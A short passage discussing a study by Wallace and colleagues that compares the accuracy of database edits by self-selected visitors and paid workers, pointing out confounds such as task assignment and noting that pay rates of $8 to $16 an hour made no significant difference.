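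Wallace and colleagues didn't ask about rare items, and their two groups differed in more than pay. The visitors knew more about computer science and were more interested in it. Of their edits, 96% were correct, compared with 76% for the paid workers. But the paid workers had to find a missing professor at a university the researchers had chosen and fill in a whole row, while visitors could correct whatever they knew. The visitors' choice of items could account for much of the gap in accuracy. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between workers paid $8, $12 and $16 an hour.
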